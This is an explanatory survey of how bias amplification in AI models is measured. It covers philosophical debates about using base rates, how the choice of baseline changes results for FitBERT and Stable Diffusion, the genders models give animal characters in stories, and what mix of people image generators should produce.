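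The problem is worst for rare outcomes. In the science tests, about 3.76% of the answers by English learners earned a top mark (about 38 in every 1,000). A scoring program that gave 38 top marks at random among 1,000 of these answers, and scored all other students' answers perfectly, would have zero amplification. It would also be right about roughly 93% of the learners' answers, because most of them deserve a lower mark and would get one. But it would give the top mark to only one or two of the 38 learners who had earned it.

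*BRIDGE the Gap* tries to reduce such mistakes through the training data. It uses a language model to rewrite the scientific content of other students' top answers in the style of English learners. The scoring program also trains on these synthetic answers, to help it recognise good science in unfamiliar English. This reduced the bias against high-scoring English learners without harming overall performance. A developer could instead have lowered the threshold for giving English learners a top mark until the totals matched, but that would have added undeserved top marks to offset the missing deserved ones.

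Wang and Russakovsky found a real case of low amplification alongside unequal error rates in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When they compared its predictions for two racial groups, amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold for calling someone high-risk. This did not surprise them, because COMPAS's designers had calibrated the scores within each group. But at every realistic threshold, the false positive rates differed widely, meaning that people who did not reoffend were much more likely to have been labeled high-risk if they belonged to one group rather than the other.

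The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), analyses bias as a systematic departure from a norm, so whether a classifier counts as biased depends on the norm chosen. Of the two gender-only classifiers, the majority classifier meets the norm of making as few mistakes as possible with the information available, and the proportional classifier meets the norm of reproducing the rates in the data. Each fails the other's norm, and both violate equalized odds. Using an amplification metric means assuming that a model should reproduce the data's rates, and someone who relies on one should be able to say why that norm suits the task.

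### Judging one person by a true statistic

Both gender-only classifiers apply an accurate statistic about a group to one of its members. Philosophers have long argued about whether people may do this, and their arguments bear directly on what a model should do with an unclear picture.

*On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) begins with a puzzle from a CIA training text. A fighter plane attacks an American aircraft in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The pilot, who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time, says that the attacker was Cambodian. It was more likely Vietnamese. Out of every 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so only 12 of the 29 planes the pilot calls Cambodian (41%) are. Most people conclude that the attacker was probably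 Cambodian. People who ignore the 85% commit what psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The same arithmetic applies to a blurred object. Suppose a photo search program must decide whether people are holding a hair dryer or a power drill. It is right 80% of the time from the object's shape alone, and 85% of such objects in women's hands are hair dryers. If a woman's object looks like a drill, the chance that it is a drill is only 41% given the base rate, so the program is most accurate if it answers "hair dryer".

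It should give this answer for every woman, because an object that looks like a hair dryer is even more likely to be one. The table shows the results for 100 women.

| Program uses | Hair dryers identified (of 85) | Drills identified (of 15) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Shape and gender | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Using gender gains five correct answers overall, and not one woman with a drill gets a correct label.

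Gendler's main example is a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington. He was one of very few black members, and nearly all the attendants were black. A woman handed Franklin her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. She clearly did something wrong, but Gendler observes that she did not neglect the base rate, since a black man in that lobby was very likely to be an attendant.

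Gendler says that refusing to use such statistics also has a drawback. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, most participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. When they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial composition, many of them, especially liberals, treated the same statistics as unacceptable to use. Gendler allows that equal premiums might be fair, and that a person could take account of a statistic and then choose to discount it, but still reaches the "sad conclusion" that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

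One reply is that the woman in the club used the wrong statistic. As Franklin told her, all the attendants were in uniform, and he was not. Among black men out of uniform, the share of attendants may have been close to zero. Bolinger notes more generally that every person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, so one rate alone does not determine how likely something is for that person. A model often has better evidence available too, such as a power cable, a hole in the wall or somebody's wet hair in the photograph. Models tend to learn gender early because it is easy to recognise, so a developer has reason to check whether they are using it in place of conclusive evidence.

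Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, question whether rationality requires anyone to adopt the group's rate. In their example, you read a reliable study of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. Then you meet Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. They say you need not think it 70% likely that she will be an assistant. In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The prior works like a set of imaginary observations, so someone might start as if they had already met one woman of each kind, or seven faculty members and three assistants. Rationality permits many priors, and Babic and Johnson King argue that the choice can reflect how much a person minds each kind of error, including on moral grounds.

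This leaves some freedom when evidence is scarce, but not much when it is plentiful. A prior of seven faculty members and three assistants moves the estimate for Mary only from 30% to about 31%, because the 500 women in the study outweigh the ten imaginary ones. To reach 50%, you would have to start as if you had met 200 women at universities, all of them faculty members. A model trained on many thousands of photographs has even less freedom.

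Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, accepts the statistics but denies that they are enough to justify a belief. In Basu's version of the club example, guests and staff dress alike, so clothing gives no clue. On a busy night the club has about 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. A black man in the lobby is therefore 91% likely to be on the staff. People happily believe that it will rain when the chance is 90%, so what is wrong with believing that this man is on the staff?

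Basu answers that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends on the stakes. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for a diner who dislikes nuts but not for one with a deadly allergy, although both have the same evidence. Moral encroachment is the view that moral stakes can raise the standard in the same way. In a club with a history of excluding black members, assuming that the man is on the staff risks wronging him, so 91% does not justify it. In Basu's version, the belief may wrong him even if it is true and nobody acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu says the same about concluding from someone's race that they tip badly, and asks what we should say if the person really does.

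Basu holds that we can wrong people, but not objects, by what we believe about them. A blurred drill is an object, but a label for it also describes what the woman holding it is doing. Another of Basu's examples suggests that this description of her is what matters. An author compiling a book about poverty in black communities in the 1930s mistakenly includes a photograph of a family who were not poor, and a photographer compiling a book about ranches in North Dakota mistakenly includes a picture of one in South Dakota. Basu finds a wrong in the first mistake that is absent from the second, because beliefs about people require a care that beliefs about ranches do not. By this reasoning, mislabelling the drill could wrong the woman.

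One worry about moral encroachment is that demanding more evidence could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If beliefs about women need unusually strong evidence, people might have an excuse to doubt a woman who says someone harassed her. Basu raises this worry and denies that the view should have that result. Still, the worry shows that asking for more evidence is not a safe rule for every belief about a disadvantaged group.

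Georgi Gardiner, a critic of moral encroachment, thinks ordinary standards of evidence can explain what went wrong. As Babic and Johnson King describe Gardiner's account, the fault is holding an unhedged belief when the evidence supports only a hedged one. The 91% figure justifies thinking only that the man is probably on the staff. This account has the advantage of keeping questions of evidence separate from moral ones. It also suggests a simple improvement for a captioning program, which could write "holding a hand-held appliance" when the picture does not show which one. But hedging only postpones some decisions, because a search for "hair dryer" must either return the photograph or leave it out.

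Bolinger's test for such decisions is whether the best course of action would change if the remaining doubt disappeared. If the woman in the Cosmos Club were certain that Franklin was an attendant, she should hand him her ticket. Given her doubt, she should wait for someone in uniform, because waiting is only a small inconvenience and a mistake would add to a harmful pattern. So she isn't entitled to assume he is an attendant. But someone who wants a drink may walk towards a man who looks like an attendant, knowing that all the staff wear nameplates and that any mistake will become clear before either of them speaks.

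The test permits some uses of gender in the case of the blurred object and rules out others. If the program is sorting its owner's holiday pictures, she can see at once that the "hair dryer" is a drill, and little harm follows. A blind person who hears the caption read aloud may have no way to discover the mistake. A guard has no time to discover it if a security camera uses a man's race to classify the blurred object in his hand as a weapon. Bolinger also gives a reason to treat chosen signals differently from traits like gender. If Franklin had gone to a costume party dressed as an attendant, he would have had little reason to complain when a guest took him for one. Similarly, a hairdresser's apron is a better reason than the wearer's gender for guessing that an object is a hair dryer.

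The problem is worse with a model than with the woman in the club, because she made one guess about one man, while a model applies the same rule to every picture it receives. Bolinger discusses a legal puzzle in which one company owns 90% of the buses in a town, and a bus of unknown ownership injures somebody. A court that relied on market share would hold that company liable for every such accident, including all those its competitor caused. The photo search program makes the same kind of mistake about women with drills. It gets 85 of every 100 pictures right, but the 15 it gets wrong all show these women.

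## Tasks with no correct answer

Unlike a photograph of someone painting, the sentence "The [blank] went on a walk" has no correct answer, because many words fit. A request for "a photo of an engineer" is similar. A picture of a chef would be a mistake, but a picture of either a female or a male engineer would satisfy the request.

In tasks like these, no single output can be wrong about gender, so an analyst can't count false positives or check equalized odds. The argument for matching fails here because its first premise is that every case has a correct answer. The analyst can only collect many outputs and compare their rates with a set of reference rates. The labels supplied the reference rates in the painting data, but here the analyst has to choose them, and that choice can determine whether a model appears to exaggerate a pattern or reduce it.

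### One model, four baselines

Wang and Russakovsky showed this with FitBERT, a program that fills gaps in sentences using BERT, an early language model from Google. They wrote 20 templates of the form "[pronoun] is a good [occupation]", each combining "is" or "was" with one of ten adjectives common in Wikipedia. The adjectives include "large" and "major", so some of the sentences were odd.

To measure task-to-group amplification, they filled in one of 32 occupations and recorded the probability the model gave each pronoun. For group-to-task amplification, they filled in the pronoun and recorded the probability of each occupation. They used these probabilities rather than only the model's top answer because the whole distribution matters when no answer is correct.

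They then scored the same outputs against four baselines. Two assume equal shares for every occupation, either half "he" and half "she" or a third each for "he", "she" and "they". The third is based on how often each occupation appears with words such as "he" or "man" in English Wikipedia, one of the texts BERT learned from. The fourth is the share of women and men in each occupation according to US labour statistics for 2016.

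| Baseline | Task to group | Group to task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, two pronouns | +0.1368 ± 0.0226 | +0.0084 ± 0.0054 |
| Equal shares, three pronouns | +0.0914 ± 0.0151 | +0.0056 ± 0.0036 |
| Wikipedia counts | +0.0372 ± 0.0307 | −0.0002 ± 0.0043 |
| US labour statistics | −0.1254 ± 0.0026 | −0.0089 ± 0.0054 |

FitBERT's output is the same in every row, but the result depends on the baseline. The model clearly amplifies the link between gender and occupation relative to equal shares. Relative to Wikipedia, it amplifies the link slightly in one direction and not measurably in the other. Both scores are negative relative to the labour statistics, so the link is weaker in the model's output than in the workforce.

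With two pronouns, the task-to-group score is the average amount by which the model's probability for an occupation's stereotypical pronoun, such as "he" for a cook, exceeds the baseline. Against a baseline of equal shares, FitBERT scored 0.1368, so it gave the stereotypical pronoun an average probability of about 63.7%. Against labour statistics, it scored −0.1254, so the same 63.7% is about 12.5 points below the baseline. This implies that the more common gender holds about 76% of the jobs in these occupations on average. FitBERT's average preference for the stereotypical pronoun is therefore stronger than an equal split but weaker than the actual gender imbalance in these jobs.

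Some of the other differences in the table come from how the metric is calculated. Adding "they" cuts the task-to-group score by a third, about what we would expect from dividing the same total among three pronouns instead of two. The group-to-task scores are small because each pronoun's probability is spread over 32 occupations. Wang and Russakovsky warn that comparing the two directions does not show which is the bigger problem.

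If the baseline for every occupation is exactly 50%, there is no pattern to exaggerate, so the formula does not define which direction counts as amplification. Wang and Russakovsky solved this by shifting each occupation's baseline by one ten-millionth towards the gender that WinoBias, a dataset of occupational stereotypes, associates with it. WinoBias takes these associations from US labour statistics, so the sign of the scores depends on the labour market even when the baseline is equal shares.

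The negative scores do not show that FitBERT is harmless. Wang and Russakovsky found that it favours "he" overall, which exaggerates the gender pattern in some occupations and weakens it in others. Suppose that men hold 80% of the jobs in one occupation and women hold 80% in another, and that a model gives "he" a probability of 85% for the first and 45% for the second. The pattern grows by 5 points in the men's occupation and shrinks by 25 in the women's, so the average change is −10 points. This counts as a reduction in bias, even though the model uses "he" more often than the baseline statistics justify in both occupations.

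Wang and Russakovsky conclude that the right source of base correlations depends on what the model is for and on the culture where people use it. For example, US labour statistics would be a strange standard for a program that writes stories in Kenya. Researchers originally defined bias amplification relative to the training data, but the Wikipedia counts only roughly approximate BERT's training data. In those counts, "She went to see the doctor" would count as evidence that the doctor is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky offer the counts as an illustration, not as a careful measurement.

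### Which part of the training data?

Counting more carefully raises a different problem, which Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts, in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. Its developers trained it on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web, so researchers can examine its training data, which is impossible for most commercial models.

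Seshadri and colleagues searched the captions for 62 occupations and took 500 pictures at random for each. They then generated 500 pictures of each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A classifier judged whether each person was a woman or a man, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 98% of a sample of 200 pictures. If women make up T% of an occupation's training pictures and G% of its generated pictures, then

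amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Each term is a distance from an even split, so the score is positive when the generated pictures are more lopsided than the training pictures. For engineers, the paper's opening example, the score is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50|, or 15 points of amplification. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts.

However, the prompts never mention gender, while 59.5% of the captions do, through words like "female", pronouns or first names. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics had captions that indicated gender, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics.

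This difference changes the baseline a great deal. About 18 in every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. If we remove the pictures whose captions indicate gender, about 6 of the 18 women and 57 of the 82 men remain, and women's share falls to about 9%. In the engineer illustration, women are 40% of the engineers whose captions indicate gender and 10% of the rest. A prompt that says only "engineer" resembles the captions without gender words, and a model that draws 10% women has not exaggerated anything relative to the pictures with those captions.

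Captions and prompts can also use a word in different senses. The captions containing "president" include the presidents of a business association, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations, but Stable Diffusion tends to draw a head of state when prompted for a president. Seshadri and colleagues therefore tried a second method of choosing the baseline, taking the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was closest to the prompt. They also combined the two methods.

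| Training pictures used as the baseline | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions without gender words or names | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only captions that resemble the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Only captions that resemble the prompt and have no gender words or names | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Every row of this table compares the same generated pictures with the model's own training data. About two-thirds of the measured amplification disappears when the baseline uses captions more like the prompts. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which studies Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers, also describes estimating a baseline from LAION as complex because captions and prompts differ.

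Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This test is partly too easy, because some captions specify a gender, as in "female mechanic," and the model drew the specified gender 98.41% of the time. Captions without gender words are a better test. For those, amplification was 2.05 points, so the model still came close to reproducing the rates in its training images.

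These results suggest that the training process is not to blame for much of what people had attributed to it. When prompts are worded like the training captions, Stable Diffusion adds little to the pattern in its data. The pictures are still a problem, because someone who asks for "a photo of an engineer" gets very few women, and hardly anyone writes prompts in the style of LAION's captions. Finding that women make up 10% of some part of the data also doesn't make 10% the right share to produce. Seshadri and colleagues note that merely preserving a bias may be undesirable.

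The explanation is also incomplete. For the prompt "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation, amplification fell from 17.57 to 8.72 points even with the most similar captions. The results for engineers are more extreme than the illustration. Women were in 20.6% of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 0% to 2.6% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced, depending on the prompt. If women are about 10% of the engineers in captions without gender words, as in the illustration, the generated pictures still exaggerate the pattern.

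The averages also leave out occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other, because Seshadri and colleagues do not count a reversal as amplification. For example, women were 65% of the supervisors in the training pictures but less than 19% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated with each of the four prompts.

The model's own rate is hardly more stable than the baseline. Women were 29% of the attorneys in the training pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 depicted attorneys as women 9% of the time when prompted for a portrait photo, and 65% of the time when prompted for an attorney "at work". An analyst who used only one of these prompts would report that the model either strongly exaggerated the gender imbalance in the training pictures or reversed it.

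Seshadri and colleagues explain that comparing a model with its training data shows what the model has added, while comparing it with real-world statistics shows how well the data and the model together reflect reality. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares image models with US labour statistics. It found that in occupations where most workers are women, Flux models exaggerated women's majority more often than they reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it.

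### Counting a character called "it"

In stories about talking animals, a writer can also avoid gender altogether. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models available in late 2025 to continue a story in up to three sentences. One version began, "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ...". They varied the animal (seven kinds), the place (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They collected 23,800 completions and classified each animal by its pronouns.

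In 57% of the stories, the model called the animal "it" or repeated its name. In 41% the animal was male, and in 2% it was female. When a model gave the animal a gender, it chose male 95% of the time.

A bear in an invented story has no true gender, so these figures also need a baseline. Walsh had already helped collect two possible baselines for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data journalism project. One covers more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. The other comes from about 1,300 people who completed nearly the same sentence as the models, without knowing the study was about gender. A third option is to assume equal shares of each gender.

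The people saw only the version with the river, so the fairest comparison uses the models' river stories. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others and show how the female share depends on how we treat the neutral characters.

| Source | "She" | "He" | Neutral or name only | Female share, leaving out neutral characters | Female share, counting half of neutral characters as female |
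|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all places | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 5% | 31% |
| Models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 8% | 36% |
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 25% | 37% |
| Children's books | 31.3% | 66.1% | 2.6% | 32% | 33% |

The models are less male-centred than the people, and far less so than the books, in how often they call the animal "he", but much worse than both in how often they call it "she". Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, though the difference was closer to five times when both wrote about the river.

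If the standard is equal shares, the result depends on whether neutral characters count as a category. If "he" and "she" should each make up half of the animals that have a gender, the models, the people and the books all have too few females, and the models are furthest off. If "he", "she" and neutral should each make up a third, the models' river stories have almost exactly the right share of "he", but the neutral share is about 32 percentage points too high and the female share is about 30 points too low.

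Leaving out the neutral characters makes the models look far more biased than people, with a female share of 8% against 25%. Counting half of those characters as female makes the two almost identical, at 36% and 37%. Counting them this way would be reasonable if readers pictured an "it" as female half of the time. If readers always pictured an "it" as male, the female share would be just the share of "she", or 3% for the models and 13% for people. Whether the models' stories match the human baseline or fall far below it therefore depends on how readers picture the neutral characters.

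The South China Morning Post reports that researchers observed parents reading aloud and found that they tended to make characters male when the book gave them no gender. If that is typical, parents often read an "it" on the page as "he", and an even split is too generous to the models. Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011) reports that researchers who studied a century of children's books suspected publishers had used animals to avoid gender. Most of the animals had a gender anyway, and gender inequality was greater among them than among human characters.

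The books are a weaker baseline for neutral language than for the balance of "he" and "she". Writers have many more chances to use a pronoun in a whole book than in a three-sentence story, and The Pudding's figures for books leave out animals that the text refers to only by name. The human completions avoid both problems, but their writers were readers of The Pudding who chose to take part, and more of them reported being women than men.

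Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral language can make gender bias worse by erasing female characters. Their results for individual models suggest this is only part of the explanation.

| Model | Neutral or name only | "He" | "She" | Female share, leaving out neutral characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
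| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it chose one, its balance of males and females was closest to the people's. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and wrote almost no female characters. Stopping a model from writing "it" might mostly produce more male characters.

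The case against neutral language is stronger for cats and birds. People wrote "she" most often for these animals, and the models were most likely to avoid giving them a gender. In the river stories, the models left 89% of cats and 99% of birds without a gender, while people left 53% and 64%. Dogs were an exception, with the models leaving 36% without a gender and people 43%. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but says that outsiders can't see enough of these largely proprietary models to confirm it. If Walsh is right, the precaution has most affected the animals that people are most likely to imagine as female.

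## What mix of people a generative model should produce

A realistic picture of an engineer almost always shows someone who looks like a woman or a man, whereas text can leave gender out. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The doctor administered the test", which doesn't specify the doctor's gender, though a photograph of the doctor usually would. An image generator will therefore produce some mix of people even if its developer never thinks about it.

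Smith and colleagues sorted research from 2022 to 2025 on image generators by the standard each paper applied. Some researchers want equal shares, such as half women and half men. The survey calls this demographic parity, though it concerns who appears in the pictures, not who receives a prediction. Others want the pictures to mirror real-world statistics, such as US labour figures. Still others ask for equal quality, which is compatible with any mix of people. By this standard, a picture of a Black surgeon should be as realistic and as faithful to its prompt as one of a white surgeon.

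Smith and colleagues found that few of these researchers defend their targets. Choosing equal shares or labour statistics as the target assumes that those shares are fair, and a generator can reach 50/50 while still serving one group badly. A developer could also aim for the shares in the training data, or leave the choice to the user or to the deployer, the company that builds the model into a product.

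### The training data's shares

Matching the training data appears to keep the developer's opinions out of the pictures. The model reproduces what people have published, as a search engine does, so objections to the result can be directed to the publishers. This target also covers every prompt, including "a friendly person", for which there are no government statistics on gender or skin tone but many pictures on the web.

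People choose the pictures they put on the web for a purpose, so those pictures are not the neutral record that the argument assumes. Guilbeault and colleagues collected the top 100 Google Images results for thousands of occupations and social roles, and found that the pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. Across the 685 occupations with matching US labour statistics, men made up 54% of the workers in the average occupation but 57.5% of the faces. In news text, the same occupations had no average lean towards either gender. A model trained on pictures would thus learn different gender patterns from a model trained on news, even though both sources describe the same workforce.

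Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, had found a similar gap. They estimated that about 45% of Google's image results would show women for an occupation in which half the workers were women. *An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison with the 2020 workforce and put the figure at 42%. It also estimated that people of colour would appear in 16% of the images for an occupation in which they were 22% of the workers.

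Pictures also differ in how they portray people. Kay and colleagues describe a "sexy construction worker problem" in which many of the women in their pictures of construction workers were portrayed as sexualised caricatures and almost certainly did not work in construction. When they asked people to rate pictures from 45 occupations, the pictures showing the less common gender for the job scored lower for professionalism and competence and higher for inappropriateness. The raters' prejudices may explain part of this. But a model that reproduced these pictures faithfully would reproduce the caricatures, even though its amplification score for gender would be zero.

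### Real-world statistics

The main appeal of matching real-world statistics is that a viewer who treats a set of generated pictures as a sample of a profession will be misled unless each group's share is accurate. These statistics also give the developer a way to correct the distortions of the web.

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (*Bias Out-of-the-Box*, 2021) tested how closely a language model already matched such statistics. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, at the time the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They collected 396,000 completions of openings such as "The woman works as a" and "The Hispanic man works as a". They matched 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to US labour statistics for 2019, and adjusted for their prompts mentioning every group equally often.

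For most jobs, the share of women in GPT-2's output was close to the real US share. Where the two differed, GPT-2 usually made the jobs look less segregated than they are. In jobs where women were under a quarter of the workers, its share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average, and in jobs where they were over three-quarters, it was 6.5 points too low. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because exceptions, such as male nurses and female plumbers, get extra attention in news and social media. They think a model should certainly not make segregation worse, but leave open whether it should reflect or correct existing segregation. A developer who adopted the US figures as the target would have to make GPT-2's output more segregated.

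In the same data, GPT-2 matches the labour statistics much less closely if we compare how women are spread across jobs instead of the share of women in each job. GPT-2 made 14% of women waitresses and 11% nurses, and its five most common jobs for women accounted for 41% of them, compared with 17% for the five most common jobs among American women. For men, the figures were 24% in GPT-2's output and about 14% among American men. "Match the labour statistics" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because a model can get the gender balance of each job nearly right and still put far too many women in a handful of jobs.

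Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, score models against both equal shares of women and men in each job and the real shares. They tested ten language models in English, French and Norwegian on sentences about people's jobs. They hid the word that gave the person's gender ("she", "the uncle") and recorded the probability the model gave each option. The normative score is the percentage of jobs for which the model's split between women and men falls between 45% and 55%. The descriptive score is the percentage for which the model agrees with national statistics about whether the job is mostly done by women, mostly done by men, or balanced. The last three columns divide the descriptive score by type of job.

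| Model and country | Normative | Descriptive | From jobs mostly done by women | From jobs mostly done by men | From balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, US | 12.5% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| BERT Large, UK | 13.7% | 40.4% | 31.6% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa Large, UK | 0.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NorBERT, Norway | 16.2% | 39.3% | 22.3% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.5% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 34.1% | 0.0% |

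A model can get a descriptive score of about a third by associating every job with the same gender, even if it has learned nothing about the labour market. RoBERTa Large's whole score came from jobs mostly done by women, which is the result a model would get if it associated every job with women. CamemBERT's score came entirely from jobs mostly done by men. These results give reason to doubt Touileb and colleagues' view that most of the descriptive scores are adequate.

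The two rows for BERT Large show why it is hard to choose a country. The same English-language model matches the US statistics for 49% of jobs and the British ones for 40%, though the lists of jobs also differ. Kirk and colleagues used US data because most of GPT-2's training material came from American sources and no other large country published such detailed figures. Those are sensible reasons for a research benchmark, but they don't make US shares right for a user in Oslo, where about half of doctors are women.

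The year of the data matters as well. Kirk and colleagues preferred the 2019 figures to the 2020 ones because the pandemic had disturbed the labour market. A developer would have to make similar decisions repeatedly, since the workforce keeps changing after a model is trained.

For many prompts there are no suitable statistics. Kirk and colleagues found no detailed figures on jobs by religion, sexuality or politics, and official data leave out much informal and domestic work. Sometimes the figures exist but seem wrong for the purpose. For the prompt "a person suspected of a crime", a developer could match US arrest records, but the mix of people in the images would then partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

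Wording can also change which people a statistic should cover. GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk. For that to be accurate in the United States, each of the country's roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres would have to employ more than 70 monks. But Kirk and colleagues point out that writers often call someone "a Buddhist man" because his religion matters to the story. The right comparison may therefore be with men who are described that way rather than with all Buddhist men, but nobody has counted them.

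How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the request. If a teacher asks for ten pictures that represent American nurses today, the obvious target is the actual mix of people in that workforce. Accuracy matters even more when a prompt is historical or otherwise factual. But if a novelist asks for a nurse character for chapter three, no fact about the workforce makes a woman or a man the better answer.

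### Equal shares

The case for equal shares is strongest for the novelist's prompt, because it gives the model no reason to favor any group. Equal shares also let more people see someone like themselves in a job. *An Image of Society* found that the mix of people in search results affected viewers' impressions of an occupation and their sense of belonging in it, and that viewers' gender and race affected their responses.

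This target assumes that we know which groups should have equal shares. If the groups are women and men, each gets half. Adding non-binary people as a third group gives each group a third, which is far above non-binary people's share of any population. Race is harder because the categories vary. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to list the relevant groups for each prompt. In one example the list is White, Asian, Black and Other, so with equal shares 25% of the people pictured would be Asian. In another it is Black, Indian, White and Asian. If the first list counts Indians as Asian, the second doubles their combined share to 50%, without anyone deciding that it should.

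Equal shares can also make the people who do much of a job less visible in pictures of it. Nizam and Davis found that one version of Stable Diffusion drew people with the darkest of six skin types in 34% of its pictures of low-status workers, such as janitors and farm workers. Aiming for equal shares cut this to 18%. That weakens a stereotype, but a charity illustrating a report on farm labour might object that the pictures no longer resemble the workers.

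Users may notice the mix too. When Kay and colleagues showed people sets of search results for various occupations, people rated a set more highly when it contained more of the gender that is more common in that occupation. They think a balanced set need not seem much worse if its pictures of the less common gender are as professional as the others. Otherwise, balancing the numbers would just produce more caricatures of female construction workers.

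### How many pictures make a mix

For a picture of one person, a target mix of women and men can only be a probability, and the user may never see enough pictures to notice it. Suppose a generator shows four of these pictures per screen and picks each person's gender independently. With a target of 50% women, one screen in eight will show four people of the same gender. With a target of 10% women, about two-thirds of screens will show no women.

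The same arithmetic affects anyone who checks a model, because a small sample can fall outside a narrow margin by chance even when the model is on target. If a generator draws women half the time, a test of 50 pictures will give a result outside 45% to 55% in nearly half of all attempts. The tester needs either a wider margin or many more pictures, which is why Smith and colleagues want pass marks to take sampling error into account. They also complain that most researchers name a target without stating how far from it a model may be and still pass. One study they cite does allow a margin of five percentage points, and found that image generators came that close to US workforce statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations.

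### Do pictures change what people believe?

A common reason for departing from the data is that skewed pictures skew people's beliefs. Smith and colleagues support this claim with experiments by Kay and colleagues and by Guilbeault and colleagues, which tested different things.

Kay and colleagues asked people recruited online what percentage of US workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a set of eight search results for an occupation, having changed the balance of women and men, and asked again immediately. Questions about the job's prestige and typical education helped to disguise the purpose. The average result was

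second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

where all the shares run from 0 to 1. Someone who first said 30% would be expected to say about 31.5% after seeing only men and 38.5% after seeing only women. The effect is statistically significant, but it is small. Seven percentage points is the difference between the two most extreme sets of pictures, and the uncertainty around it runs from about 2 to 12 points. Raising the share of women in pictures of engineers from 10% to 50% would raise the estimate by only 2.8 points.

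Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger and more recent experiment with a nationally representative US sample, which 423 people finished. Participants looked up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News and uploaded a picture or a written description of each. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

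The researchers compared the strength of these associations, ignoring their direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants who searched for images gave ratings averaging 0.06 stronger than either of the other groups, while those who searched for text gave almost exactly the same ratings as the control group. The difference was much larger for some occupations. People who read about models rated "model" −0.32 on average, while people who looked at pictures of them rated it −0.62. The experiment replicated an earlier one by the same researchers.

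This is good evidence that looking at pictures strengthens gender associations more than reading does. But the experiment did not compare skewed pictures with balanced ones, so a developer can't use it to predict how much beliefs would change with a different mix of pictures. Participants also chose which pictures to upload, and Kay and colleagues found that people tend to choose pictures that fit the usual gender for a job. So some of the close match between uploads and ratings may come from beliefs participants already held.

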